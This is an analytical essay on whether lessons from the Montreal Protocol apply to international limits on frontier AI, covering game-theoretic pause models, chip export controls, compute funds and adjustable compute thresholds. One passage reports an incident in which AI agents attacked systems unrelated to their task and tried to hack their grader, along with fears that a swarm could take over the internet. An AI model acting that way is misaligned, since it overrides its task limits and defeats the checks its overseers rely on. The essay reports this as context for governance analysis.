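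Neumayer's study of six treaties and 175 countries, summarised by Bellelli and colleagues, offers some further evidence that the trade ban mattered. A country's imports and exports helped to predict whether it ratified the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not the other three, including Kyoto. Countries also influence each other on treaties without trade bans. In a sample of more than 200 agreements, countries were up to 80% more likely to ratify if all their neighbours had.

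All these studies describe typical countries, but what happened to the ozone layer depended on the largest consumers of CFCs, together with China and India. A ratification study gives each of these countries no more weight than a small island state. No statistical method can show whether the treaty would have survived without China, because that question is about a single decision.

### Favourable conditions or good design

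In 1994 Barrett wrote that theory suggested the Protocol might not have raised the world's net benefits much above what countries would have achieved by acting separately. He later gave much more credit to the trade ban, but still grants that the initial conditions were unusually favourable. A treaty with the same clauses might have failed if the largest consumer had expected to lose from it or if industry had seen no prospect of a substitute.

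Methyl bromide gives some idea of how much conditions mattered. The treaty still worked, since American exemptions shrank almost every year, but it worked slowly because growers had no single good substitute.

China and India are the best evidence that the treaty's design affected what countries did. They joined within two years of being offered a fund, although the benefits they would get from ozone protection had not changed much. Substitutes had also improved and the evidence of harm had become stronger, which may also have influenced their decision.

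Comparisons across many treaties also suggest that design affects membership. In the studies that Bellelli and colleagues survey, tighter obligations discouraged ratification, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties attracted more members if they offered developing countries money or technical help, or if they took effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined. However, negotiators choose these clauses. Rich countries may agree to a fund mainly when they badly want a treaty, and then they will also press others to join. Joining a treaty also doesn't guarantee that a country will cut pollution.

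Supporters of several accounts contrast the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits only for industrial countries and did not ban trade with countries outside the treaty. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada ratified it but later withdrew. One study found that Kyoto reduced the exports of countries with limits by about 10%. Barrett would expect this if production could move abroad freely, but Bellelli and colleagues suspect that the boom in Chinese and Indian exports inflated the result. Sunstein blames the payoffs, because the United States expected Kyoto to cost it far more than it would gain. Kelsey points instead to limits that were too weak to change what industry wanted.

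We cannot tell which of the five accounts is right by comparing Montreal and Kyoto, because the two treaties differed in all five ways at once. Each account names an advantage that a treaty might have or lack, which makes 32 possible combinations, and these treaties are only two of them. To isolate the effect of the trade ban, we would need a treaty like Montreal without the ban or one like Kyoto with it, and governments have tried neither.

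### The evidence for each account

| Account | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone paid for the United States** | The United States cuts CFCs whatever others do | EPA's estimates of costs and benefits; the 1978 aerosol ban | No comparable cuts in other uses before 1987; White House economists' warning about free riders |
| **Producers stood to profit from substitutes** | Producers support a worldwide limit once they expect to sell substitutes | DuPont's change of position in 1986 and its call for a faster phase-out by 1991 | DuPont's opposition in 1980, when CFC profits were already poor; most substitutes still years from market in 1987 |
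| **The trade ban changed the game** | Countries join once enough of their trading partners have | Faster ratification through trade ties, as Wagner found; controls in South Korea and Taiwan | China and India's refusal to join before the Fund; little influence from trading partners in the study by Beron and colleagues |
| **Payments and later deadlines brought in developing countries** | Large developing countries join when others cover their costs | China and India's decisions to join after 1990; the rapid growth in membership that followed | Mexico's early ratification; Taiwan's controls without access to the Fund; an export ban agreed at the same meeting as the Fund |
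| **Adjustable limits made deep cuts possible** | Modest limits lead to investment in substitutes, then to stricter limits | The revisions of 1990 and 1992; the growth in research after 1987 | The failure of repeated climate talks to produce similar cuts; new science in 1988 that might have led to stricter limits anyway |

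## Whether limits on frontier AI would pay a country or a company

Two of the five accounts explain the Protocol's success by payoffs that existed before anyone signed it. The United States stood to gain from its own cuts, and DuPont came to expect profits from substitutes. For limits on AI to succeed in the same way, some country would have to stand to gain from limiting its own AI, or some company would have to expect to profit from the limits.

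Training and running frontier AI models takes compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity they need. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides compute among three uses: serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. A chip can do only one of these at a time, so a company that slows its capability research has more compute for serving customers and improving safety.

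*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the possible harms from AI by cause. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. AI systems may pursue goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. The way societies use AI can also cause harm, for instance by putting many people out of work or concentrating power in a few hands.

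In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

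### What happens to a leader that stops alone

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The model runs from the point when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from the first point to the second in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own systems. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

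The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so catching up takes longer than six months. When the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the ratio of catch-up time to the original lead is

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If copying contributes four times as much, the ratio is about 2, and a six-month lead lasts about a year. Gan assumes a catch-up time of 12 months and infers that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first.

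The chance of a global catastrophe depends on what the leader does with that time and on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's systems.

| Chance of catastrophe | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
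| Leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader slows down but keeps its lead | 41% | 86% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, the leader can greatly reduce the risk by acting alone. It can lower the risk to 29% by itself, and a one-year pause by both countries would lower it only slightly further, to 27%. The leader can't pause for longer without being overtaken, but it can slow down. In the fourth row, it puts 5% of its compute into capability research instead of 50%, and 25% into safety instead of 5%. It stays ahead because the follower does so little research of its own.

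In the second column, acting alone achieves little because the follower's systems remain dangerous after the leader has finished. The case for acting alone therefore depends heavily on the assumption that those systems would stop being dangerous, which nobody has been able to test. With CFCs, American cuts reduced the damage whatever other countries did, though by 2100 growth elsewhere would have cancelled almost all of the benefit.

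### When restraint would pay whatever a rival does

A lower risk of catastrophe may not persuade a government that also cares about who controls the technology. In a separate part of the model, Gan gives a country a payoff of 1 for surviving and 4 for sole control of advanced AI. The two countries share control equally unless only one advances. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

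Each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Gan acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the game changes if a government puts more weight on survival. The first row below has Gan's numbers, and the other two use the same formula with higher values.

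| Value of survival | Both pause | Only this country advances | Only the rival advances | Both advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

When survival is worth 9, pausing is the dominant strategy, just as cutting CFCs was for the United States according to EPA's figures. When survival is worth 5, a country prefers to advance if its rival pauses and to pause if its rival advances. Even a very large error in EPA's estimates would not have changed the best choice for the United States, but with AI, a much smaller change in what a government values changes which game the countries are playing.

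The best argument that a country benefits from restraint whatever its rivals do is that some of the danger comes from its own systems. In Gan's race, if the danger ends once the first country finishes, the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. A badly tested model can also damage the hospitals, banks and power companies that use it, which are likely to be in the developer's own country. A government that makes companies test their models protects its own citizens even if no other government does the same.

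This argument supports some kinds of restraint better than others. Testing models and guarding them against theft cost little compared with stopping research, just as giving up spray cans cost little compared with replacing refrigerants. A long pause is harder to justify, because a country that paused could still be attacked with a rival's AI. The engineer Philippe Fauchet argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that American limits would be symbolic at best if China and Europe followed different rules. That is an overstatement if much of the risk comes from American systems, but it is a fair objection to relying on American limits alone.

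### Why time works against an agreement

In Gan's game, a country gets 2.5 if both countries keep to an agreed pause, but 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses. Inspections can remove this incentive to cheat. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes its own programme and both get 1.0. With a 32% chance of discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

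Inspectors have to discover the cheating before the follower catches up, and they have less time the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that the countries keep installing chips during the pause and that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute, so it catches up faster even though the capability gap has not changed. The inspectors then have to work more intensively, which costs more.

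| Months into the pause | Months for a cheating follower to catch up | Cost of inspections to each country | Payoff from cooperating, after inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at about month 19. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation lasts until about month 32, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If the countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until about month 25. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than any of these periods.

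If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it catches up sooner, in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible at the original cost of inspections.

Racing remains an equilibrium even with inspections. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too and 0.6 by waiting, not counting what it pays for inspections. Both good and bad outcomes are stable, as with the ban on trade in CFCs.

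Greater fear of AI does not necessarily make an agreement easier. Inspections deter cheating only if a country that detects it would resume its own programme. In the earlier table, a country that values survival at 5 gets 3.8 by continuing to wait and 3.4 by resuming, so its threat to resume is not believable. Gan finds the same problem when the game uses the much higher risks from the 18-month scenario. Safety research has to make a race less dangerous before the threat becomes believable, and an agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

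These dates depend on assumed costs and values, so they are useful mainly for showing which changes help. Gan also assumes that the follower wins something important just by passing the paused leader. In one version, the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first after resuming. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

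### What the American and Chinese governments have done

The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on AI, but on measures much more limited than a pause. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and at the White House in September, according to CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). Before the second meeting, the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that an analyst expected AI talks to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

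Each side can use a hotline to warn the other of an accident, but a hotline doesn't limit what either may build. The Vienna Convention of 1985 likewise set no limits on CFCs.

The American government has also been willing to restrict one of its own companies. The Washington Examiner reports that the government pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. It did not wait for China to restrict Chinese companies, which suggests that it saw a benefit in acting alone. But it acted against the use of existing models, which is only weak evidence of whether it would stop companies from developing better ones.

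Amodei thinks a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In Gan's terms, he places a high value on control. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

### The companies' proposals for common limits

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that by September executives increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own.

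Pachocki made a specific proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.69 in this case.

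Pachocki expects new and transformative capabilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write out.

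Companies might have little time to agree on limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

The choice of measure could also favour some companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, as David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. The models predict the word equally well, but the second has half the log-perplexity and appears much closer to the limit. Developers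 could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character.

On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea of limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They also say building smarter AI remains imperative. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of their statement, notes that the statement sets no first threshold and no test for passing it.

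The companies have accepted some disadvantage by being cautious. OpenAI says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. These delays are short, and OpenAI's record is mixed. In September its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released a new model three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

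A rule like Anthropic's could backfire if only one country adopted it. In Gan's scenario, if the leader waits some months before using new models in research, the risk from its own systems falls from 75% to 68%. But the global risk rises from 80% to 87%, because the delay slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable AI too.

### Who would profit from a common limit

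A company can want a limit even if it has nothing new to sell. Suppose customers spend 10 a year on the best available models, and two companies each spend 4 a year on improving theirs. If both keep going, they split the sales and each earns 1. If both stop, each earns 5. If only one stops, the other takes all the sales and earns 6, so neither stops alone.

DuPont and its European rivals faced the same kind of dilemma, and AI companies find it similarly hard to escape. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support. He argues that companies could coordinate the pace of development without losing their commercial advantage.

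In the example, though, the gain lasts only until other companies reach the limit. If a third company matches the first two and competition reduces total sales to 3, each earns 1, no more than the first two earned by racing. DuPont expected the difficult chemistry of CFC substitutes to keep smaller competitors out. A limit on capability would instead help competitors catch up, since it stops the leaders from moving ahead. Companies near the frontier but behind the leaders may therefore gain more from the limit than the leaders.

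The most profitable response to a limit may not be the safest. Gan assumes that a company racing at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, which leaves 45% for customers. If it stopped capability research, it could roughly double what it sells. In this model, a one-year pause lowers the risk from 80% to only 71% if the leading company uses the freed compute to serve customers, but to 29% if it uses that compute for safety research. A limit would have to require some safety work to get most of the benefit.

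### Looking for a counterpart to CFC substitutes

Unlike the companies in that example, DuPont also expected to sell a substitute. In AI, the substitute might be narrow AI, which does a single task such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that such tools could provide most of the benefits people want from AI without the dangers of autonomous general systems. The writer Gwern Branwen responded to an earlier version of this idea in 2016, arguing that systems able to act for themselves would be more useful and so would win in the market.

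A refrigerator works much the same with a different refrigerant, but a protein model cannot replace an assistant that a customer uses for many kinds of work. A limit on training general models could also make some narrow products worse, because they may depend on that training. Pachocki argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from a single general process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

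Another possibility is a safer design that does the same work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025, advocates "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would be closer to a true substitute if it worked as well as an AI agent, but customers who want AI to carry out tasks may find it less useful. Amodei expects safety to attract buyers even without a limit. He says Anthropic's safety practices have helped it recruit staff, and that competitors have copied them as a result, but he sees a similar effect on customers only sometimes. There is therefore not yet much sign of a market like the one DuPont hoped for.

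Safety services, such as testing, auditing and monitoring, already have buyers. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, with access like that of its employees, and proposes a law to require testing and audits. These measures would create business for evaluators, but their services accompany frontier AI rather than replace it. If companies stopped developing new models, evaluators would have less to test and could lose business during a long halt. Fauchet doubts that the industry can police itself and asks whether companies, governments or an independent body would check compliance.

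The closest counterpart to DuPont's substitutes may be the monitoring methods that Pachocki's proposal would require. If companies could not pass a limit without better ways to understand their models, the first to develop them could move ahead while its competitors waited. That would give every company a commercial reason to invest in safety, but it would also give the first company a reason to keep its method secret, even though everyone would be safer if it shared the method. DuPont could tell governments in 1986 that substitutes were about five years away, because chemists already knew many of the molecules, but nobody can yet say how long it will take to develop a reliable way to monitor AI that is more capable than the people checking it.

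## Trade bans, funds and adjustable limits in proposals for AI

Since existing payoffs do not clearly favour restraint, an agreement on frontier AI would depend heavily on its design. Several proposals contain versions of the ozone treaty's trade ban, fund and adjustable limits. All three devices require governments to know what the others are doing, which is harder with AI because atmospheric measurements cannot detect a secret training run. Each device's success with ozone also depended on its own set of conditions.

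### Selling chips only to members

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades.

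The coalition would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so companies had already passed the proposed limit.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

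Only members could buy AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then other ways of disrupting the work.

Two earlier proposals also restrict trade with outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests an international body that would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries made with the help of AI, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep chips from countries that would undercut their rules.

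The import ban has the same weakness as the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs, which the ozone parties rejected as impractical. Inspectors could not tell by examining a drug or a car part whether an AI model was used in designing it. Certifying countries avoids part of this problem, since customs officers only need to know where a product came from. But a company in a certified country could still use an AI model in an uncertified country and sell the result as its own.

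CFCs crossed borders inside refrigerators until the parties to the Montreal Protocol banned trade in those too. A ban on selling chips has a similar gap, because a company can rent chips in another country over the internet.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it has now tried to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent access to them instead. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

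Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. Chinese companies could therefore, without triggering the new requirement, rent enough compute for a run that Scher and colleagues would ban. The American government wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough compute to rival American ones, and does not limit how much American companies use.

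Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The requirement does not cover chips for American companies in those countries if exporters report the sales. The agency says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips. Like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, these measures use trade to put pressure on third countries, but one government sets the terms and can change them at any time.

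### Whether outsiders would believe the threat

The ban on CFC imports was believable because members wanted to stop production from moving abroad. Governments have an even stronger reason to withhold AI chips, because a nonmember with enough chips could train a model that endangered members too. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

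The American government has also been willing to lose sales, but its policy has not been steady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

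Officials still disagree about how to regulate chip sales abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security published the new rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

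Politics in Washington may now favour stricter controls. Jensen Huang, perhaps the strongest advocate there for selling AI hardware to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Members of Congress who distrust China are using the scandal behind his resignation to promote three bills that would further restrict technology exports, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

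The United States could not carry out the threat alone. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need.

In the earlier example with 100 countries, the tipping point was fifty because each party closed an equally valuable market to outsiders. Half a dozen governments could deprive an outsider of nearly all advanced chips, but a single supplier could also break the ban by continuing to sell. Taiwan could not become a party to the Montreal Protocol, but it would be essential to a chip ban, and China would have to accept some arrangement for including it.

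### How much China would lose by staying out

The ban would hurt most countries badly because they have no prospect of making their own AI chips. China is the main exception. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. China's output has probably grown since Kessler spoke, and the controls give it a strong reason to keep investing in making its own chips.

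Chinese developers have also done well with fewer chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that their best models remain about seven months behind American ones. A ban that leaves a country only seven months behind seriously handicaps it commercially but may not make it accept limits it dislikes.

The ban would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a country would need only a 27th as much after three years. Waiting did not reduce a refrigerator manufacturer's need for CFCs in this way.

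China could retaliate too. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics, cars and weapons need, and in 2025 it tightened its export controls on them. As in the ozone example, retaliation raises the number of members an agreement needs before joining becomes the better choice.

### What joining could offer a country already under controls

A threat of punishment works only if compliance ends the punishment. A country that joined the Montreal Protocol could immediately trade in CFCs with other parties. But the chip controls already imposed on China include no provision for lifting them if China limits its AI.

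In the example with 100 countries, a country that joins pays 3, and one that stays out when all the others have joined loses 5.94 in trade. Suppose the country staying out thinks there is a chance *r* that the others will still refuse to trade with it after it joins. Joining then restores only 5.94 × (1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 3 only if *r* is below about 49%. If China thinks the United States is more likely than not to keep the controls even if it joins, the prospect of having them lifted gives it too little reason to join.

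Chinese leaders have grounds for thinking so. Morrison Foerster sees the controls as part of a wider effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. The new rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were friendly but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

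Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making China a founding member. The chip ban would target everyone else, and China would join because its leaders had come to fear superintelligence. China would also get monitored access to chips, an equal place on the council that runs the agreement, and an end to American progress towards superintelligence. Stopping American progress is probably the most valuable of these to a country that is behind. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the Chinese nor the American government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

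The chip ban is therefore unlikely to bring in China, but it could draw small and medium-sized countries into an AI agreement, as Article 4 probably drew them into the Montreal Protocol. Malaysia or Brazil, for example, would gain a concrete benefit from an agreement that replaced American licences with a right to buy chips.

Selling chips to new members carries a risk that selling them CFCs did not, because a country could join, buy chips and then leave with the means to break the limits. Chips go out of date within a few years, but a chip factory can produce for much longer, so members would have more reason to be cautious about selling chipmaking machines.

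### Paying countries to accept limits

Industrial countries offered China and India money to join the ozone treaty, whereas the closest AI proposals would offer technology. O'Keefe proposes sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that join, and Scher and colleagues propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Sharing compute has political support, but so far mainly as development aid. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It was meant to narrow the gap between growing risks and many countries' capacity to respond, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

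Summit participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most used for AI. The summit's Call to Action also asked for more investment in AI in developing countries. Xinhua's report on these proposals, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), mentions no requirement that recipients accept limits. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms".

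Without such a condition, the pools would not work like the Multilateral Fund, which pays for specific reductions. Governments could add the condition fairly easily, because a regional pool puts many chips in a few known places, where inspectors could check their use, and its managers could refuse access to a country that broke the agreement.

Offering compute as an incentive carries a risk that the ozone grants mostly avoided. Factories could not make CFCs with the equipment they received for producing substitutes, but chips that serve hospitals can also be used to train a prohibited model. O'Keefe's title recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

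### What it costs to give up a lead

Some of the costs of limiting AI would fit the Multilateral Fund's rule of paying only the extra, or incremental, cost of complying. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from a data centre that rents chips for all purposes. An agreement then prohibits large training runs there, which reduces the country's income to $80 million a year, and inspections cost it another $5 million a year. Its incremental cost is $25 million a year.

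Nobody can put a monetary figure on what the United States and China would give up under an AI agreement. A lead in AI is valuable partly because the other country does not have it, so one country may gain from the other's loss. Which country needs compensation therefore depends on whether the agreement preserves the gap between them or closes it.

Suppose the lead is worth 20 to the country that ends up with it, and the current leader has a 70% chance of keeping it if both countries race. Suppose also that an agreement to stop is worth another 3 to each country in safety.

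| | Both race | Both stop and the gap remains | Both stop and share the lead equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| **Follower** | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| **Total** | 20 | 26 | 26 |

Stopping raises the two sides' combined payoff by 6, whether the gap between them remains or they share the lead. If the gap remains, the follower loses 3 because it gives up its chance of overtaking, so the leader has to pay it at least 3. If they share the lead, the leader loses 1, so the follower has to pay it at least 1. Industrial countries paid developing ones under the ozone treaty, but an AI agreement that closed the gap might require China to compensate the United States. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks.

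Negotiators could not easily agree on such numbers. The cost of converting a factory can be roughly estimated from its accounts, but only a government knows how much it values a lead, and it has good reason to exaggerate. Paying in chips would also change the gap the payment was meant to compensate for. A bargain between the two countries would more likely involve concessions on other matters, such as tariffs or export controls, than a fund with a list of eligible costs.

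A fund would be better suited to other countries. Unlike China and India, which could demand a lot for limiting CFCs, few of these countries could demand much for not building frontier AI, because few could build it soon. But they could host data centres for companies trying to avoid limits elsewhere, and they might lose investment by refusing. A fund that compensated them for this loss would need a cut-off date, like the one for CFC factories, so that nobody built a data centre just to collect the payment.

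### Limits that have to tighten just to stay the same

Unlike a limit on CFCs, a limit on training compute has to tighten over time to keep the same effect. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to hold capability constant. In a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level at which Scher and colleagues would only start monitoring training.

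The ozone treaty's adjustments take about a year to come into force, which is too slow for limits on AI computation. After a delay that long, companies would need only a third of the permitted computation to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. A single invention can reduce the computation needed even more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

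In response, they would restrict research that makes frontier AI more capable, so that a limit on computation stays effective for longer. They would also let a small executive council, at first only the United States and China, change the limits, because fewer governments can decide faster. Other members would be bound by limits they could not vote on, whereas developing countries had a vote under the ozone treaty.

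### When to relax the limits

The parties to the Montreal Protocol always knew which way to adjust its limits, since the safest level of CFC production was zero. Under most proposals to limit AI, the limits would eventually end, because governments want the benefits of more capable models once they can build them safely. Finke looked for guidance in eight earlier cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what had to be achieved before the restrictions ended.

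He compares several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. A good condition should reflect the real danger (accuracy), be easy to confirm (verifiability) and leave governments enough control over their own affairs (sovereignty).

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
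| Research and society are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, and better preparation scores highest on it, but nobody knows how to define better preparation. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

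Finke's proposal adapts the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised research first and agreed on limits later. He thinks AI moves too fast for that order, whereas ozone loss was slow and roughly steady. He would impose limits at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which would let members respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. Four months is about how long the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre. In Gan's model, a country that cheats later in a pause catches up faster, so even four months could become too long.

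The expiry date is a weakness in Finke's plan, because a government that wants to resume the race can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs, by contrast, was due to take effect by default.

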